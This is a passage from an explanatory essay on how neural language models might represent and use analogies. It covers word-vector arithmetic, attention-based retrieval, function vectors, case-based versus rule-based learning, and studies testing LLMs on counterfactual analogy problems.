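Finally, she should explain where the likeness ends. The airline's bank could sell the planes, but a special oven may be worth little to anyone else, so a default by the bakery could cost the lender a larger share of its money. In the atom, the attraction comes from electric charge instead of gravity, and physicists no longer think that electrons travel around the nucleus as planets travel around the sun.

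A good match does not prove that the inference is true. PHINEAS inferred that heat needed a path because water had flowed through a pipe, and it could identify physical contact as a likely path. Physicists once reasoned in a similar way that light must travel through a medium, the ether, because other waves did. The comparison was reasonable, but the ether does not exist.

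## How might a network represent analogies drawn from experience?

The consultant can name the airline, explain how its loan matches the bakery's, and drop the comparison if the owner finds a fault in it. A language model might also advise against the loan because the bakery would depend on one customer. Its training text may have included the airline's story, along with thousands of others about firms that lost their main customer. But training does not file these stories separately. Each one slightly adjusts the same parameters, so the airline could have left any of several traces:

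- The model may have stored the airline's story and, in effect, recall it.
- It may represent dependence on one customer as a direction in latent space, the same for bakeries as for airlines.
- It may have learned a procedure for comparing cases, which it applies to whatever cases appear in the prompt.
- It may have learned only a general rule about loans, which the airline's story helped to teach. In that case there is no analogy to find.

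The advice could be identical whichever of these is true, so researchers have to look inside the network or change its training data to tell them apart. When they use training-data attribution to look for stored instances, they usually find influence spread over many passages, so most research on analogy has concentrated on the other possibilities.

### Relations as directions

Some older language programs represent each word by a single vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. In the early 2010s, researchers noticed that simple arithmetic on these vectors seemed to solve analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?":

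king − man + woman ≈ queen

In an invented two-dimensional space, the first number rises with royal rank and the second with femaleness. Man is at (1, 2), woman at (1, 4), king at (6, 2) and queen at (6, 4). The step from man to woman is (0, 2), and adding it to king gives (6, 4), which is where queen is.

Real word vectors have hundreds of dimensions and never fit so neatly, so the program answers with the word nearest to the point where the sum lands. By convention, it may not answer with any of the three words in the question. This convention turns out to matter a great deal. Suppose queen is at (6, 7) instead. The step from king to queen still points in exactly the same direction as the step from man to woman, but it is longer. The sum lands at (6, 4) as before, which is now 2 away from king and 3 away from queen. The nearest word is "king", and the program answers "queen" only because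 "king" is forbidden. (These programs actually compare angles, but that gives the same order here.)

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested the method on a standard collection with 14 kinds of analogy. When he allowed every word as an answer, the nearest word was the third word of the question, the equivalent of "king", in 93% of cases and the second word in another 5%. He then excluded the question's own words, as is conventional, and tried leaving out parts of the sum. In one set of vectors, the full method was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 31% using only "woman" and "king" and about 24% taking the nearest neighbour of "king". For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, and even a step in the opposite direction was right 45% of the time, because a noun's plural is often the closest word to it.

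The direction helps, but much of the method's success has other causes. The method can also fail when the direction is present, as in the example with the longer step, if the sum lands too close to the starting word. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) splits the score into separate terms and finds that the distance between words such as "king" and "queen" usually outweighs the direction they share with the other pair.

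There is also a mathematical reason to expect such directions. According to *Analogies Explained* (2019), the sum lands near "queen" to the extent that the words "man" and "queen" together predict the same surrounding words as "king" and "woman" together. The direction summarises how people use these words across a huge number of sentences, and nobody can trace it back to any one of them. If a model represented dependence on one customer as a direction like this, it could treat the airline and the bakery alike, but nobody could tell from the direction whether the airline's story had played any part.

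### Comparing cases inside the prompt

Transformers, which include nearly all of today's large language models, also compare things while they read a prompt. Their attention layers resemble the look-up in a nearest-neighbour language model, except that the stored items are the earlier words of the prompt. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head does its own look-up. For the current word, a head calculates a query vector q. Every earlier word i supplies a key vector kᵢ for matching and a value vector vᵢ with the information to pass on. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head calculates:

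wᵢ = e^(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(q·kⱼ)

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

Suppose a prompt describes three past borrowers and ends with a question about a new one, and a head's matching scores for the three are 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If only the first borrower defaulted, and the value is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, the output is 0.67. The output is a sum of remembered outcomes weighted by similarity, the same kind of calculation that Medin and Schaffer proposed for human categories.

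The resemblance can be exact in simple systems. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove that some ways of adapting to context are equivalent to kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and past ones. Their proof assumes fixed features, a linear output and squared error, conditions that a large language model does not meet. Such a model also has dozens of layers, and each attention head works on vectors that already mix information from several words. A large attention weight on the first borrower therefore does not prove that the answer depended on him.

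One kind of attention head that researchers have identified, the induction head, continues a pattern by matching and copying. In the prompt "bakery refuse florist approve bakery", an earlier head adds information to each word about the word before it, so "refuse" is marked as following "bakery". At the second "bakery", the induction head finds the word with that mark and raises the probability that "refuse" comes next. This retrieves a past case, but the case is from a few words earlier, and the match is between identical words.

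A function vector, also called a task vector, is closer to an analogy. If a prompt gives the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short" and then the word "early", the model has to infer the relation from the examples and apply it to the new word. A function vector is a vector inside the model that represents this operation, here "give the opposite", separately from the words in the examples. Researchers can test a candidate vector by adding it to the model's calculation for a prompt without examples and checking whether the model performs the same operation. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, regard this work as evidence that models can represent relations, but point out that it mostly covers simple tasks and does little to explain how models use the vectors in more complex reasoning.

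Lee and colleagues therefore ran their own tests on three open models, using analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". They kept an analogy only if the model could recall both facts and could not find the answer without the first pair. They then blocked attention from the last word of the prompt to one earlier position at a time. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers clearly lowered accuracy, so the vector for "Jane Austen" seems to contain the information the model needs from the first pair. When they decoded these vectors, they recovered the relation "author of" much more often when the model had answered correctly.

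They also tried to repair wrong answers. First they replaced the first pair with another pair that had the same relation and came from an analogy the model had solved. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the vector for the second item ("Jane Austen" in the example) to the position of the word "as". These are the percentages of wrong answers that each step corrected:

| Step | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
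|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the first pair | 38.4 | 35.6 | 32.3 |
| Copying the vector, for the remaining errors | 38.1 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Both steps together | 61.9 | 55.3 | 49.8 |

Copying a vector provides strong evidence because it directly changes the model's calculation. However, the figures for copying come from the best combination of layers, so a combination chosen in advance would probably correct fewer errors. Both steps also covered only three relations. The replacements show that the models used more than the relation itself. Any book and its author illustrate the same relation, so a model that used only the relation would have given the same answer whichever pair came first.

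### Cases or rules?

Examples are harder to change in the training data than in a prompt. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) did so by training models on arithmetic with some of the problems withheld. They reasoned that a model that had learned the rule of addition would not need to have seen similar sums to solve the withheld ones.

GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was trained on a random 70% of the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and got all the others right. When the training set instead included every sum except a square block of 441, in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, the model could still do the withheld sums near the edges of the block. It failed in the middle, even though it now had over 95% of all the sums to learn from. With a block half as wide, it got every sum right. Similar failures appeared in four other tasks, including word problems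 about chickens and rabbits, and in larger models.

Teaching the model to write out each step of the addition changed which sums it got wrong. It could now do 42 + 43, because it had seen 4 + 4 in the tens column of many other sums. It failed on 47 + 48, because adding 4 + 4 and a carried 1 in the tens column occurred only in the withheld block. The model had learned to reuse steps it had seen, but not the general rule for carrying.

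Hu and colleagues call this case-based reasoning, but they claim only that the model depends on similar training examples, not that it looks them up. The holes could also appear because the network learns many rough rules, each for a limited range of numbers, and needs examples from around 50 to learn the rules for that range. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something like this in several language models. Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and these "heuristics" together explained most of the models' accuracy. The researchers conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor follow a proper algorithm.

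Other experiments show that transformers can learn rules. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022), small networks trained on artificial data classified a combination of features they had not seen. They followed a rule when the relevant information came from training, but went by resemblance to the examples when it came from the prompt. Training on sequences that required a rule made them apply rules to information from the prompt as well. Hu and colleagues also got much better results by putting the rules of addition in the prompt and training models to quote and follow them. After 100 training examples with numbers of at most five digits, GPT-3.5 was over 95% accurate on twelve-digit numbers.

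Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, designed a test in which relying on similar cases is bound to fail. A row of cells contains zeros and ones. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of ones appear among the cell and its two neighbours, and 0 otherwise. Gray never showed the network the result for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns. Suppose that pattern is 101, which gives 0. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell, 001, 111 and 100, all give 1, so a nearest-neighbour program will wrongly predict 1.

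The network can still learn the missing result indirectly, by predicting several steps in a row and feeding each prediction into the next. Training never scores the cell that follows 101, but a wrong value there causes errors at later steps in cells that training does score. With 50 rounds of training, the network recovered the missing result in 8 of 80 runs. With longer training on patterns that had failed at first, it succeeded in 47 of 60. In a related task, it succeeded in all ten runs when it predicted several steps and in none when it predicted a single step.

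This refutes the claim that transformers can never go beyond similarity to their training examples, and Gray claims no more than that. It doesn't contradict the result about holes in addition. Training pushed Gray's network to find the missing result, because getting it wrong made its other predictions worse, whereas GPT-2 could get every training sum right without learning to do the withheld ones. Whether a network relies on cases or rules therefore seems to depend on what its training rewards, and a large language model may well do both.

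### Can language models reason by analogy?

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on several kinds of analogy problem, without any training on the task. They concluded that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to reason by analogy. Some of the problems were letter puzzles like the ones Copycat solves, such as what ijkl should change to if abcd changes to abce.

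Sceptics suspected that GPT-3's training text contained similar puzzles. Damian Hodel and Jevin West's *Response* (2023) therefore used an invented alphabet, which was unlikely to have appeared in that text. Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used several. In one, b and u are swapped, so the letter after t is b. If aucd changes to auce, qrst should therefore change to qrsb. Other alphabets shuffled up to 20 letters or used symbols instead. On the simplest puzzles, people were right 75% of the time across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. The models' accuracy fell as the alphabets became stranger, while people's stayed fairly steady. Both people and models did badly on harder puzzles.

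Lewis and Mitchell also tested grids of digits with one entry missing. In the original problems, the missing entry is always in the bottom right corner. They moved it elsewhere or replaced the digits with symbols, with these results:

| | Original grids | Missing entry moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

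The models did better than people on the original grids but much worse when the gap was moved, although the pattern was the same. GPT-4 could identify the gap's location in all nine positions, so it could interpret the format. In story problems, which answer came first also affected GPT-4's choice but not people's.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already responded to an earlier version of the letter tests in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argue that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, since the solver has to find each letter's position in a list. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to find the positions, it did about as well as people. Many of its mistakes also followed a sensible alternative rule, as people's mistakes often do.

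The reply makes a fair point, but counting may not be the whole explanation. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models could usually name the next letter in an invented alphabet when asked directly. The version of GPT-4 with code also wrote out its reasoning, while the version without it had to give only the answer, so the improvement could be partly due to the extra reasoning. Counting letters also does not obviously explain why moving a gap in a grid caused so much trouble.

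Some later results are better. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3 matched people on one kind of analogy, though GPT-4 and Llama-405B did not. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models that reason in writing scored between 83.1% and 90.5% on analogy problems, higher than their scores for deduction. These scores come from a fixed set of problems, so they do not show how the models would cope with altered ones, which was the point of the dispute. But most of the failures come from models from 2023 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about the models of 2026.

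Finding an analogy may be harder for these systems than judging one. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports a test based on 340 pairs of analogous stories. When GPT-4 and Claude had to pick the matching story from the whole collection, they did little better than chance. People had a similar weakness when they tried to recall the story of Karla the hawk.

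### Inside a network that has learned an analogy

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained a small transformer on an artificial world in which they knew the right analogy. The world has two groups of entities with the same relations. If Ann has relation 17 to Bob in the first group, for example, then her counterpart Xena has relation 17 to his counterpart Yuri in the second. The network learns these facts and most of the pairs of counterparts, written as "Ann f Xena", where f is a special symbol. The researchers then test it on pairs left out of the training data. It can find the missing counterpart only by comparing the entities' relations, as in structure mapping.

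The network first memorised its training facts, then learned to combine two facts into a third, and learned the analogy last. It failed to learn the analogy when there were too few kinds of relation to tell the entities apart, or when the training data left out most of the pairs of counterparts. In some runs it learned the analogy and later lost it. Making the network larger did not reliably help.

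When the network succeeded, it seemed to use the same arithmetic as the word vectors:

counterpart ≈ entity + f

The attention layer carried information about Ann to the position of f, and the network added the vector for f to get close to Xena. Minegishi and colleagues tracked this process with two measures. The sum of the squared distances between counterparts fell before the network learned the analogy. The second measure, how closely the step from each entity to its counterpart points in the direction of f, rose as the network learned.

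They then prompted two versions of Gemma 2, an ordinary language model, with a similar puzzle. In the later layers, counterparts moved closer together as the right answer became more probable. This is weaker evidence, because counterparts can be close without being separated in the same direction. If one counterpart is one unit to the left of its partner and another is one unit to the right, the sum of squared distances is the same as if both were one unit to the right. Linzen criticised the word vectors on similar grounds. Plots of Gemma's vectors show the two groups lining up, but Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is correlational and that researchers still need to test it by changing the vectors directly.

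Lee and colleagues looked for a mapping between two stories by comparing the model's vectors for every word in them and counting the pairs in which each word was the other's best match. In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the model chose the right analogy, the original story had more such matches with the analogous story than with one that merely used similar words. When it chose wrongly, the misleading story often had more. These matches look like a mapping that a person could read, but the researchers did not test whether altering them would change the model's choice.

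Studies also differ in what they count as an analogy. *Feature Resemblance* (2026), a theoretical study of a simplified transformer, defines an analogical argument as inferring that two things that share some properties also share another. In Gentner's terms, that could be ordinary similarity, so a mechanism for it would not necessarily explain how a model could draw an analogy from an airline to a bakery.

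### What a readable analogy would require

To find an analogy in a network, researchers would have to identify the source case, such as the airline's loan, and the mapping between its parts and those of the bakery's loan. They would also have to show that both affect the model's advice. If the airline had kept its customer, the advice about the bakery should be less cautious. If the bakery sold to fifty shops, the supermarket would no longer correspond to the airline's only customer, and the advice should also change.

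The Structure-Mapping Engine meets these requirements, but it relies on descriptions written by people rather than learned from experience. For trained networks, the best evidence concerns analogies whose source is in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues changed the first pair, the answer often changed. They also changed answers by copying a vector that carried the relation, although a single relation such as "author of" is much simpler than a mapping between two loans. Minegishi and colleagues' small network has the nearest thing to a full mapping, but nobody has yet shown by direct intervention that this mapping produces the answers.

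Even less is known about sources in the training data. Hu and colleagues showed that withholding examples changes a model's answers, but they withheld hundreds at a time, and the examples were arithmetic problems of the same kind. The sums over past cases that Yan and colleagues extracted from networks list individual cases, but they don't map the parts of one case onto the parts of another. Nobody seems to have shown all three things for an analogy that a network drew from its training.

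In a small experiment, researchers could train a network on stories about invented companies, with a lesson that appears only in the airline's story, and then ask it for advice about the bakery. They could train it again with a different ending for the airline, and a third time with the original ending but a different cause for the default, such as the price of fuel. If the advice about the bakery changed accordingly, and the researchers could find the matching parts inside the network, they would have a readable analogy. A large language model has probably been trained on thousands of stories with the same lesson, so changing one of them might not affect its advice.
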